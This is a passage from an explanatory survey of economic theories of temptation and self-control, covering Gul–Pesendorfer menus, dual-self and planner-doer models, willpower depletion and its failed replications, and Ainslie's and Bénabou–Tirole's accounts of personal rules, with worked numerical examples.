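This case requires a weaker form of Continuity, because a tiny change in the burger can make the menu's value jump. Of two almost identical burgers, one may be slightly less tempting than the dish and the other slightly more. She eats the dish when the first burger is on the menu but gives in to the second.

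She now behaves like a person in Strotz's model who has preferences u in the morning and v at lunchtime, and who foresees the change. Gul and Pesendorfer still draw a different conclusion about her welfare. In Strotz's model, taking the burger away helps her morning self and hurts her lunchtime self, whereas in theirs she is one person and is clearly better off. Since her behaviour is the same in both models, the conclusion about her welfare depends on how the economist describes her.

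### Wanting commitment and being able to resist

The agent's wish for commitment depends on how far u and v diverge, while her self-control depends on how far u + v, which determines her choices, diverges from v. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the wish for commitment and self-control can vary independently. The table compares three women who agree that the dish is worth 10 and the burger 4 but differ in how much the burger tempts them.

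| Burger's v | Value of the menu with both | Most she would pay for the vegetarian restaurant | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Dish |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Dish |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | Burger |

The women with a v of 3 and a v of 8 both want commitment, though only the first can resist temptation. Paying for commitment is therefore not proof of a weak will. The woman with a v of 3 eats the same lunch as the woman with a v of 0, who does not want commitment because she is not tempted. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, the untempted woman exercises no self-control.

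### Saving

In 2004, Gul and Pesendorfer extended the model to an endless series of decisions. Each option consists of something to consume today and a menu for tomorrow, which contains further options of the same kind. Saving more today gives the agent a better menu tomorrow.

Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a version with present bias. If today's consumption brings utility u(c) and tomorrow's menu is worth W, the commitment ranking values the option at u(c) + δW. The temptation ranking values it at γ[u(c) + βδW], where γ is the strength of temptation. The value of tomorrow's menu already allows for the cost of resisting whatever is on it. Adding the two rankings and dividing by 1 + γ shows that she chooses whatever maximises

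u(c) + [(1 + γβ)/(1 + γ)]δW

The fraction in square brackets is the present bias that an observer would see in her choices between fixed spending plans. With β = 0.5, it equals 0.75 when γ = 1 and falls towards 0.5 as γ grows, so her choices are less biased towards the present than her temptation is.

For example, suppose a woman with δ = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 will receive a bonus. Spending it at once would give her 6 units of utility, and saving it would give her 8 a period later. Her temptation ranking assigns 3 to spending and 2 to saving. She saves because the two values for saving add up to 10, while those for spending add up to 9. Resisting the temptation to spend reduces her utility by 1, leaving 7. Before the bonus arrives, she would therefore prefer a locked account that yields 7.5 to an open one that yields 8. If she were one of a series of selves who would save anyway, she would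 have no reason to accept the lower return. Gul and Pesendorfer infer that investors might pay extra for an illiquid asset even if it never prevents them from spending.

The extended model also avoids a technical problem with Strotz's model, which can be ill-defined over more than two periods of choice because a person with no power to resist may react abruptly to a small change in what tempts her. Ahn and colleagues explain that even a little self-control smooths out these jumps, so one set of equations can give the value of every menu.

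### More than one temptation

Set Betweenness makes the theory refutable, because a person who prefers each of two menus to the two combined violates it. Dekel and colleagues describe a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but may face chocolate cake, potato chips or both. She would find either snack harmful and the two together worse, so she would prefer a menu of broccoli and cake, or one of broccoli and chips, to a menu with all three. Under Set Betweenness, the combined menu cannot be worse than both of the smaller ones.

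She might rank the menus this way because she doesn't know what she will crave. Suppose broccoli is worth 3 to her and either snack is worth 0, and she is equally likely to crave the salty snack or the sweet one. She eats the snack she craves if it is on the menu, and otherwise eats the broccoli. Broccoli with one snack is then worth 1.5 on average, and broccoli with both is worth 0. She might also find two snacks harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer had mentioned both possibilities but set them aside to keep their model close to the standard one.

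In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a dieter treats frozen yoghurt as a compromise between broccoli and ice cream. She prefers a menu of broccoli and yoghurt to yoghurt alone, because she might eat the broccoli. She also prefers to have yoghurt added to a menu of broccoli and ice cream, in case she cannot bring herself to eat broccoli. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent cannot have both preferences. If adding broccoli to yoghurt makes her better off, she is certain to choose broccoli over yoghurt, so adding yoghurt to a menu that has broccoli can only create more temptation.

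Dekel and colleagues repair the model by letting temptation take several possible forms:

V(A) = Σ qᵢ max[u(x) − cᵢ(x, A)]

Here qᵢ is the probability that temptation takes form i, and cᵢ is the cost of choosing x from A in that case, summed over every temptation involved. The commitment ranking u is the same in every case, so the dieter knows what is good for her but is unsure what will tempt her.

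They replace Set Betweenness with two weaker axioms. Under the first, every menu contains an item she would be at least as happy to be bound to as to keep the whole menu, so she never values flexibility for its own sake. Under the second, if adding an item improves a menu, she must expect to choose that item sometimes. If the menu also contains something she ranks higher, she would therefore strictly prefer being bound to the higher-ranked item over keeping the menu.

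The repaired model can explain why people often commit themselves more or less tightly than they turn out to need. Someone who knew exactly what would tempt her would do neither. Underestimating her present bias can also lead someone to set herself too small a fine for giving in, but it cannot explain a needlessly large one.

The repaired model does not account for guilt or pride. A dieter who always eats yoghurt when she can may enjoy it more if ice cream was available, because she feels virtuous, and less if broccoli was available, because she feels guilty. Her pride violates the axiom about flexibility, because she prefers a menu of yoghurt and ice cream to either food alone, even though she never eats the ice cream.

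### Restraint that becomes harder

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula makes the cost of self-control rise in proportion to the temptation resisted. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, suggest that each further bit of restraint may be harder than the last. They keep Set Betweenness and weaken Independence, which allows the cost to be a convex function φ, one that rises ever more steeply:

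U(A) = max[u(x) − φ(max v(y) − v(x))]

Their example is a dieter who skips dessert when only a small one is available, but eats the small one when a large one is available too. Suppose that u is 10 for no dessert, 8 for a small one and 0 for a large one, that v is 0, 1 and 3 respectively, and that an option's value is its u minus the square of the temptation resisted. With only the small dessert available, skipping it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and eating it is worth 8, so she skips it. With the large one available too, having no dessert is worth 10 − 9 = 1, the small dessert 8 − 4 = 4 and the large one 0, so she eats the small one. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent could never switch like this, because she ranks options by u + v whatever else is on the menu.

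Noor and Takeoka apply the same idea to a well-known puzzle about risk. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter. The explanation assumes that people would like to take the gamble but are tempted by the safer option. Cutting the probabilities reduces both the temptation and the benefit of resisting it to a quarter, but it reduces the effort of resisting to less than a quarter, so a person who gives in to temptation in the first choice may resist it in the second. Noor and Takeoka say that economists need further experiments before attributing these choices to effort that rises faster than temptation.

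*Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) traces the idea of rising costs to Fudenberg and Levine, who modelled a long-run self that restrains a series of short-run selves.

### Temptation that a person fails to foresee

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent knows in the morning exactly how strongly the burger will tempt her. Ahn and colleagues drop this assumption by giving her one temptation ranking that she expects to have, v̂, and another that she actually has, v. She values menus using u and v̂ but chooses from them using u + v.

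Suppose she expects the burger's v to be 3 when it will really be 8, and that going to the vegetarian restaurant means a walk that lowers her payoff by 4 units. She thinks avoiding the burger is worth only 3, so she goes to the restaurant that serves both meals, expecting to eat the dish. She eats the burger and ends up with 4. If she had predicted v correctly, she would have taken the walk and ended up with 10 − 4 = 6.

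*Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, an earlier paper by the same three economists and Yves Le Yaouanq, defines a person as naive if she likes having a menu at least as much as being bound to what she will actually choose from it. That definition does not suit someone for whom resisting temptation takes effort, because she may choose salad over cake and still prefer a restaurant without cake.

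The newer definition compares her forecast with her choice. Suppose she would rather be bound to p than to q. If she strictly prefers the menu {p, q} to {q}, she expects to choose p from {p, q}. She is sophisticated if she expects to choose p exactly when she will choose it. She is naive if she expects to choose p whenever she will, and strictly naive if she also sometimes expects to choose p when she won't. Ahn and colleagues prove that, apart from extreme cases, naivety means that the utility she expects to maximise, u + v̂, is equivalent to a weighted average of u and u + v, so she expects her choices to be closer to her commitment ranking than they will be.

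To detect such mistakes, an economist has to observe both how a person ranks menus and what she later chooses. Toussaert's 2018 experiment collected both, and Ahn and colleagues cite it as evidence for Gul and Pesendorfer's account of self-control. Economists cannot run this test where people have no commitment devices to choose between, as in many decisions about saving.

The definition covers only misplaced optimism about the strength of temptation, so it excludes a person who expects to crave sweets but craves salty snacks instead. Ahn and colleagues also argue that no definition of naivety can satisfactorily handle both costly self-control and random choice, so theirs is hard to combine with Dekel and colleagues' example of a dieter whose cravings are uncertain.

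## The view that a long-run planner restrains short-run impulses with limited means

Gul and Pesendorfer treat resisting a hamburger as a loss of utility but do not explain why resisting takes effort. Other economists trace the effort to a conflict between two simultaneously active parts of a person, one that cares about her whole life and one that cares about what she can enjoy now. The far-sighted part can restrain the short-sighted one, but doing so either takes effort or is possible only up to a limit.

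### One planner and many doers

The planner-doer model comes from *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper by Shefrin and Thaler (1978), later published under the same title as Thaler and Shefrin (1981). It starts from a gap in Strotz's argument. At three in the afternoon, a man wants fish for dinner but knows that by dinnertime he will want meat. He has no reason to buy fish at three unless he thinks his afternoon taste is the better guide. A man who always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, does have a reason to phone in his order at three, since he himself considers the large order a mistake. Shefrin and Thaler call the part of him that makes this judgement the planner. In their view, Strotz had described a person made up only of doers, the short-run selves that the planner tries to restrain.

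In their model, each period has its own doer, who controls that period's spending and cares about nothing else. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once. The planner cares how all the doers fare over the person's life, but it cannot spend or save itself and can only influence what the doers do.

The planner can restrain the doer by changing his incentives, for example by making him feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes him spend less, but it also reduces his pleasure in what he buys. The planner adds guilt only until the loss to today's doer from a little more guilt would equal the gain to later doers, who will have more money and need less guilt.

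The planner can also impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed sum each period. A rule that someone else enforces requires no guilt, so it doesn't reduce the doer's pleasure. But outside enforcement can be expensive, and nobody can list in advance every situation that might justify an exception.

Shefrin and Thaler compare this choice with one firms face. A bank owner who handles loan applications herself may use both a credit-scoring formula and an interview, because the interview reveals things the formula misses. If she hires an equally skilled employee who gets no share of the profits, he may be careless or favour his friends. She may then do better to drop the interview, or to let him decide only when an applicant's score is close to the cut-off.

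People use both methods on themselves. An alcoholic who takes Antabuse, a drug that makes her sick as soon as she drinks, has changed the doer's incentives. College basketball players did the same when they asked professional teams for a $10,000 bonus on graduation, since a degree would otherwise bring them nothing until their playing careers were over. A gambler who takes only as much cash as he is willing to lose relies on a rule. Rules may also explain why some savers borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher interest rate than the accounts paid. Withdrawing the money would have been cheaper, but it would have broken a rule against touching savings, and the loan came with a repayment schedule.

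The model predicts that a compulsory pension will raise a person's total saving, because the doers cannot reach the money. Shefrin and Thaler cite a 1965 study in which Cagan found that members of pension plans saved more in other ways than non-members. Munnell reanalysed his data and found that members' other saving was neither higher nor significantly lower. These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. People who like saving may choose employers that offer pensions, and the tax advantages of pensions make it unclear what a planner without self-control problems would do.

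A later version of the model explains why the same sum can be more tempting in one form than another. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (2025), Shefrin describes people who mentally divide their money into current income, assets and future income, and who find restraint harder when drawing on a large account. Breaking into a protected account also carries a fixed penalty, however little they take. The model therefore predicts that someone with a credit card will either pay the whole bill or borrow a substantial amount, rather than leave just one dollar unpaid.

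### A game that reduces to one decision

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, formalized this view as a game between a long-run self and a short-run self. Each period has two phases. The long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes the short-run self's preferences for that period and lowers the utility of both. The short-run self, which cares only about the current period, then chooses the action it now prefers. The long-run self gets the same utility from each period as the short-run self, but it also cares about later periods. It cannot commit in advance to its choices for the whole game.

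The short-run self never looks ahead, so the long-run self can bring about any action by finding the cheapest change of preferences that makes the action look best. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcomes of the game are therefore the same as the choices of a single decision-maker who maximises the sum over all periods of

δᵗ[u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action in period t, u is the immediate utility it brings and C is the cost of getting the short-run self to take it. In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the pleasure forgone:

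C(a) = γ[highest u available now − u(a)]

Suppose a treat gives a woman 5 units of utility now and takes away 8 later, and that δ is 1. Eating it leaves her 3 units worse off overall, while resisting it leaves her 5γ worse off, so she resists only if γ is below 0.6. But if she can arrange today that there will be no treat next week, she always does. The arrangement takes nothing from today's short-run self, so she has no impulse to resist in making it. It leaves her 3 units better off if she would have eaten the treat and 5γ better off if she would have resisted it.

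The woman's long-run self has no present bias, but restraining her impulses takes effort. Someone who saw her eat today's treat and cancel next week's might therefore think she was present-biased. A person with present bias eats the treat if 5 exceeds 8β, and this woman eats it if 5(1 + γ) exceeds 8. These conditions are the same when β = 1/(1 + γ).

The two accounts can make different predictions over several periods. Fudenberg and Levine apply their model to O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a woman who must miss one of four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report. If she works on one of the first three Saturdays, she loses the value of the film plus γ times that value in self-control. If she waits until the last Saturday, she has to work, so she has nothing to resist and loses only the value of the film. She never plans to work on the second or third Saturday, because she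 would always lose less by working on the first. With a γ of 1, which corresponds to a β of 0.5, she works on the first Saturday and loses 6, rather than waiting until the last and losing 13. In the series-of-selves model, the sophisticated woman works on the second Saturday.

The model also predicts a single saving rate, whereas models with a series of selves can have many equilibria. Suppose the woman's utility is the logarithm of her spending, her δ is 0.9 and she can spend all her wealth immediately. Without costs of self-control, she would save 90 per cent of her wealth each period. With them, she saves a fraction δ/[1 + γ(1 − δ)], or about 82 per cent when γ is 1, because saving more would take too much restraint.

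She can avoid the problem by keeping her money in a bank and deciding there, where there is nothing to buy, how much cash to take to a nightclub. She withdraws 10 per cent of her wealth, spends all of that cash and saves the rest of her wealth without effort. Fudenberg and Levine's equations imply that if she unexpectedly wins money at the nightclub, she spends all of it as long as the win is smaller than γ times the cash in her pocket, although she would save most of the same sum if it arrived in her bank account.

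They use this difference to explain a puzzle about risk that Rabin described in 2000. Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Under the standard theory, someone who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000. Hardly anyone would refuse that second bet. In the bank model, a woman with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in the bank refuses the small bet because she judges it against the $300, but accepts the large one because she judges it against her whole wealth.

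### Hot and cold modes

Fudenberg and Levine assume that restraint is always possible with enough effort. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that it takes no effort at some times and is impossible at others. In a cold mode, an addict weighs the consequences and does what she thinks best. In a hot mode, which cues such as places or smells can trigger, she uses the drug regardless of what she would choose in the cold mode. Their model assumes that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues, and that they understand this and manage it.

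For example, suppose an evening in a bar is worth 4 units to a recovering alcoholic, and a relapse would make her 10 units worse off. She goes if the chance that the bar will trigger the hot mode is below 40 per cent. If further drinking raises that chance from 20 to 50 per cent, she stays away. Her cold self plans rationally, but it can restrain her drinking only by choosing which cues she meets.

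On this account, a drink in the hot mode is a mistake, whereas a woman with a high γ who eats a treat has made the best of a hard choice. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel describe drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a malfunction triggered by a cue. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* extends the approach to sudden changes in generosity and willingness to take risks. It also derives restrictions that researchers can test by combining people's choices with other kinds of data.

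Brain scans seemed at first to support a division into two systems. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) scanned people choosing between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. Parts of the brain associated with emotion and reward were more active when one of the sums was available immediately, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Levine cited this study when they argued that a model with two selves fits the structure of the brain better than a model with a separate self for each period.

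Kable and Glimcher (2007) disputed that reading. They found that activity in several of the same reward areas rose and fell with the value each person placed on a delayed sum, even when the delay was months long. If activity in these areas reflects the value of every reward, it may be higher for immediate money only because people value it more. The dispute does little harm to the economic models, which are about choices. Fudenberg and Levine allow that their two selves may be subsystems that jointly determine the behaviour of a single self. But the dispute does weaken the biological case for preferring their model.

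### Why restraint may become harder

Better evidence for limited means comes from an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), which Fudenberg and Levine describe. Subjects memorised a two- or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad at a table on their way to a second room, where they reported the number and their choice. When the desserts on the table were real, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41 per cent of those remembering two. When there were only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Holding a long number in mind seems to have made it harder to resist a strong temptation, and the photographs were not very tempting.

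A higher γ for people with a longer number to remember would fit these figures. Fudenberg and Levine prefer to assume that memory and restraint use the same mental resources, and that each further unit is harder to supply than the last. If remembering digits makes restraint harder, they reason, then restraint should also make further restraint harder.

Suppose that using x units of these resources causes a loss of x², that refusing cake takes 2 units, and that choosing fruit instead gives a woman a long-run benefit of 6. With nothing else on her mind, she loses 4 by refusing cake, so she takes the fruit. If she is already using 1 unit to remember a number, refusing cake raises her total use from 1 unit to 3 and her loss from 1 to 9. The extra loss of 8 is greater than the benefit of 6, so she takes the cake.

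The dessert figures fit both explanations, but an experiment that gave subjects only a small chance of receiving the dessert they picked could distinguish them. If the effort of restraint rises faster than the temptation, more subjects would choose fruit, because the weaker temptation would take less effort per unit to resist. If effort is proportional to temptation, as Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms require, the chance of receiving the dessert would make no difference.

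### How far ahead a temptation reaches

In Fudenberg and Levine's original model, the short-run self lives for exactly one period, so the predictions depend far too much on how long a period is. A person can cancel a treat one period ahead with almost no effort, but cancelling it in the same period is as hard as refusing it, even if a period lasts one second. The model also implies that impatience drops once, after the first period, and then stays level.

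In the data, impatience declines more gradually. Myerson and Green asked people how much money now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays. Their answers implied a yearly interest rate of 132 per cent over the first week, 82 per cent over the rest of the first month, 26 per cent between one and three years, and about 7 per cent between ten and twenty-five years. The money was hypothetical, but later studies with real payments also found a gradual decline.

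*Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) deals with both problems by giving the short-run self some concern for the future. The short-run self discounts each further period by δμ instead of δ, where μ is at least 0 and less than 1. The self-control cost of an action therefore depends on how much the action reduces the short-run self's best possible prospect, including future pleasures.

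If γ and δ both equal 1 in the treat example, and the later cost of 8 is too remote for the short-run self to notice, refusing the treat n periods ahead has a self-control cost of 5μⁿ. When μ is 0.8, this cost is 5 on the day, 4 one period ahead, 3.2 two periods ahead and about 2.6 three periods ahead. Refusal is worth 3 to the long-run self, so she commits only if she can do so at least three periods ahead. Dividing time into shorter periods no longer changes the result, because μ moves closer to 1, so the cost still falls at the same rate per day.

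The new model also explains why a person might turn down a single offer of wine but drink a bottle that she keeps at home. She has to refuse the offer only once, but the bottle is still there the next day. One long commitment takes less self-control than a series of short ones. If δ is 0.9 and μ is 0.8, refusing the bottle every period forever takes 2.8 times as much self-control as one final refusal.

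The model also becomes too sensitive to timing if each extra unit of restraint takes more effort than the last. Suppose the effort, measured in the same units as pleasure, is the square of the pleasure forgone, and each of two treats offers 1 unit of pleasure but leaves the woman 2 units worse off overall. If the treats arrive a moment apart, she refuses both, since each refusal takes 1 unit of effort. If they arrive together, refusing one takes 1 unit and refusing both takes 4. The second refusal would therefore take 3 more units of effort and save her only 2, so she accepts one treat. To avoid this sensitivity, Fudenberg and Levine assume that restraint draws on a stock of mental resources that recovers over time, so that two refusals in quick succession take about as much effort as two at once.

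### Willpower as a limit and as a stock

If willpower is a quantity, the simplest assumption is that each choice has a fixed limit. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, describe a person who has a commitment ranking u, a temptation ranking v and an amount of willpower w. She can choose any option whose v falls short of the most tempting option's by no more than w, and she takes the one with the highest u:

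max u(x), subject to max v(y) − v(x) ≤ w

A person with no willpower always takes the most tempting option, as in Strotz's model, while a person with enough willpower maximizes u, as a standard planner does.

With an intermediate w, she may compromise. Suppose fruit has u = 10 and v = 0, yoghurt has u = 6 and v = 3, and ice cream has u = 0 and v = 5. If w is 3, she chooses fruit when the only alternative is yoghurt. When ice cream is also available, the v of fruit is 5 below that of ice cream, which is more than w allows, so she eats yoghurt. *Revealed Willpower*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that such choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out picking yoghurt over fruit on one menu and fruit over yoghurt on another. Noor and Takeoka's dieter, for whom restraint becomes steadily harder, also violates the axiom, but under the rule here, restraint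 within the limit w does not reduce the dieter's utility.

*Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges* (Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman, 2012) instead models willpower as a stock that a person uses up over time. In the model, a person decides how fast to eat a cake. Eating more slowly than he is tempted to depletes his willpower, and greater restraint depletes it faster. Once the cake is gone, he has nothing left to resist and can use any remaining willpower for other tasks.

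In the paper's main illustration, the cake is leisure. A student has 24 hours before an exam and must study for six of them. He would enjoy his free time most if he spread the work evenly and studied for a quarter of every hour. Suppose, for example, that studying for a fraction q of an hour uses q² units of willpower while he still has leisure to spend. The even plan uses 1.5 units. If he studies for only a tenth of every hour, his 18 hours of leisure run out after 20 hours and he has used 0.2 units. He then has to study for the last four hours without a break, but this takes no willpower because he has no leisure left.

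Ozdenoren and colleagues find that a person should almost never spread his consumption perfectly evenly, even if he has enough willpower to do so, because willpower has other uses. A student, for example, needs some to concentrate during an exam. Because the same stock of willpower serves every purpose, a person can seem patient about work and short-sighted about food without having two discount rates. A rich man who copies a poor man's spending will use more willpower, since he still has money he must resist spending after the poor man has run out.

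The model allows self-control to decrease or increase over time. If practice strengthens willpower in the long run, as exercise strengthens a muscle, the person has a reason to show more restraint at the start.

### Whether willpower runs out

The case that willpower is a limited stock rests largely on experiments by Baumeister and other psychologists. In a typical experiment, a randomly chosen group of subjects first did something that demanded self-control, such as leaving tempting food uneaten. All the subjects then did an unrelated task, and the first group gave up sooner. Vohs and Faber found that such subjects also spent more of their experimental earnings on merchandise. Psychologists call the effect ego depletion, and a 2010 survey of the published experiments put its average size at about 0.6 standard deviations.

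Much larger tests have since found little or no effect. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Hagger and colleagues (2016) reported one experiment that 23 laboratories ran on 2,141 people. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Baumeister and Vohs objected that the first task, spotting the letter "e" in words, did not require subjects to break a habit and so may not have demanded much self-control.

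Vohs then led a test that answered this objection by using different tasks. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3, roughly the size Vohs and her colleagues had predicted. Dang and colleagues (2021) found a statistically significant effect in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people, but it was only 0.10. A small effect may exist, at least for some tasks, but it is far weaker than the early experiments suggested.

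These results most weaken the case for Ozdenoren and colleagues' model, in which restraint in one part of life leaves less willpower for another. They also weaken the case for the stock of mental resources in Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model, though less severely. If those resources recover within a few minutes, the stock can still explain why refusing two temptations a second apart is as hard as refusing both at once, but not why someone who eats sensibly all day gives in at night. The large tests used short laboratory tasks, so they do not rule out that a whole day of restraint is tiring.

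In Thaler and Shefrin's planner model and Fudenberg and Levine's original long-run-self model, restraint can be costly without making the next act of restraint harder, so neither model needs a stock of willpower that runs down. Masatlioglu and colleagues' limit applies separately to each choice, so it doesn't need one either. Nor does Shiv and Fedorikhin's dessert experiment, in which subjects had to remember a number while they chose. But Fudenberg and Levine, and later Shefrin, also cited depletion research to support the assumption that the costs of restraint rise. That assumption now depends more heavily on experiments in which people resist temptation while doing something else.

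## The view that people govern themselves by personal rules and resolutions

A man who decides to jog twice a week, or to smoke only after meals, can repeal his rule whenever he likes, and no lock or fine enforces it. It is therefore not obvious how the rule could restrain him. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) raise the same puzzle about people who keep their rent and their spending money in separate envelopes, since nothing stops someone who lives alone from taking spending money from the rent envelope.

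The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that personal rules work by changing what a person thinks she is choosing. A smoker with a rule against smoking treats one lapse as evidence about her later choices, or as a precedent for them, and therefore sees much more at stake than one cigarette. On this view, willpower is a way of choosing that needs neither an outside device nor a stock of mental energy.

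### Choosing a whole series at once

Ainslie's account rests on hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and ever more gently after that. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, divides the amount of a reward by 1 plus its delay times k, a measure of impatience. If k is 1 and delay is in days, the formula is

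value = amount / (1 + days)

A reward loses half its value over the first day of delay but only about 3 per cent between days 30 and 31.

Suppose a woman can have 4 units now or 10 in two days. The 10 is worth 10/3, or 3.33, so she takes the 4. Now suppose the same choice will come up four times, ten days apart, and she settles all four today:

- Taking the smaller reward each time is worth 4 + 4/11 + 4/21 + 4/31 = 4.68.
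- Waiting each time is worth 10/3 + 10/13 + 10/23 + 10/33 = 4.84.

So she waits, because only the first of the smaller rewards is immediate, and in the three later pairs the larger reward is worth more to her. With three choices instead of four, the smaller rewards would still be worth more in total, at 4.55 to 4.54.

Bundling makes no difference to an exponential discounter, because every repetition of the choice has the same ratio between the two rewards. Ainslie thinks it makes little difference under the present-bias formula either. In his example, four rewards of 10 arrive ten periods apart, and the first alone is worth 1. Together they are worth 2.15 on a hyperbolic curve but 1.11 on an exponential one, which discounts the later rewards almost to nothing.

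That comparison assumes a low δ. With a β of 0.35 and a δ of 1, the smaller reward is worth more in a single choice (4 against 3.5), but waiting is worth more when two choices are taken together (7 against 5.4). Ainslie accepts that bundling can work for someone who already discounts the long run gently, but replies that infants and animals discount steeply, so adults must have learned their patience somehow. The effect of bundling is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, but it does not show which of the other two formulas is right.

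Kirby and Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. For each student they found a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal, then announced that the same choice would come up five times, ten days apart. According to Bénabou and Tirole, 33 per cent switched to the larger, later sum when they were free to choose differently each time. The figure was 46 per cent when the experimenters suggested that the first choice was the best guide to the others, and 84 per cent when one choice settled all five.

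The 84 per cent supports the arithmetic, but those students had no later temptation to resist. The suggestion that today's choice predicts later ones is closer to a personal rule, but the sample was too small to show that the rise from 33 to 46 per cent was more than chance. Some of the 33 per cent may have been wavering, since the experimenters had looked for the smallest immediate sum that each student would prefer. A 2019 review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, counted four bundling experiments, three of which found greater patience. Ainslie and Monterosso found the effect even in rats, which waited for more sugar water when one choice fixed the next three trials. Bundling therefore doesn't require reasoning about rules, though people probably need such reasoning to link free choices together.

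### Making an exception just this once

The woman with four choices could do better than either series by taking the 4 today and waiting on the three later occasions, which is worth 5.51. On the next occasion, the same reasoning will favour another exception. The bundle restrains her only if she believes that giving in today would change what she does later.

Ainslie answers that she predicts her own behaviour partly from what she sees herself do. If she takes the 4, she becomes less confident that she will wait in future, which gives her less reason to wait next time. He compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do badly if everyone cheats. A later self cannot punish an earlier one, but it may stop cooperating because cooperation now seems pointless.

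Restraint today can be worthwhile without guaranteeing restraint later. Waiting today is worth 0.67 less to the woman than giving in (3.33 rather than 4), while waiting on all three later occasions is worth 0.82 more to her than giving in on all three. Restraint today is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of restraint later by at least 81 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from one choice. If the series has ten choices, 48 points are enough. The threshold keeps falling as the series grows, so a rule with no end date is in this respect easier to keep than a rule for a month.

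Ainslie supports his account with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight, refusing tonight's cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after tonight, refusing seems unnecessary. Ainslie concludes that tonight's cigarette matters to her only as a precedent. The example shows that a belief in precedents could motivate someone, but not how many people have that belief. Ainslie concedes that people seldom report it when asked directly.

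If Ainslie is right, a good excuse threatens a resolution as much as a strong craving does. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't predict how she will behave the rest of the year, but she can reason the same way about her birthday and her friend's. Rules should last longest where there is an obvious line, such as the one between some drinking and none. Ainslie cites figures suggesting that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually stop, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieters have no such line because they have to eat something, but the body also resists weight loss, which could explain the gap.

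### A lapse as bad news about oneself

Bénabou and Tirole work out when a rational person should lose confidence after a lapse. In their model, she doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out during a craving, but afterwards she can't accurately recall how the craving felt, so she infers her strength from what she remembers doing. After a lapse, she concludes that she is probably weak, and if she expects to fail, she won't try to resist. Because she foresees this, she has an extra reason not to lapse.

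For example, suppose that on each morning of a weekend a woman either smokes freely, for 2 units of immediate utility, or tries to abstain. If she gives up in the afternoon, she gains 3 units later. If she holds out, she suffers 3 units of craving and gains 10 later. Her β is 0.5 in the mornings. In the afternoons it is 0.7 if she is strong-willed and 0.4 if she is weak-willed, and at first she thinks the two are equally likely.

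If she holds out on Saturday afternoon, she later gets 7 more units than if she gives up. If she is strong-willed, those 7 units feel like 4.9, which exceeds the craving of 3, so she holds out. If she is weak-willed, they feel like 2.8, so with nothing else at stake she would give up. But on Sunday morning she would remember giving up and conclude that she was weak. Trying again would then feel like 1.5, less than the 2 from smoking freely, so she would not try, and she would end Sunday with 2 units instead of 3. This loss of 1 raises Saturday's stake from 7 to 8, which feels like 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. That exceeds the craving, so she holds out. On Sunday afternoon she has no reputation left to protect, so she gives up.

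Her restraint on Saturday depends on her later forgetting how weak she felt but remembering any lapse. If she could recall the weakness exactly, holding out would do nothing for her confidence. If she had less than an even chance of remembering a lapse, the stake would fall below 7.5 and she would give in. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that diaries and envelopes help because they make lapses harder to forget. Someone who has lapsed would rather not write it down, but a blank page also suggests a lapse, so a diary can work as long as a convincing lie takes more trouble than it is worth.

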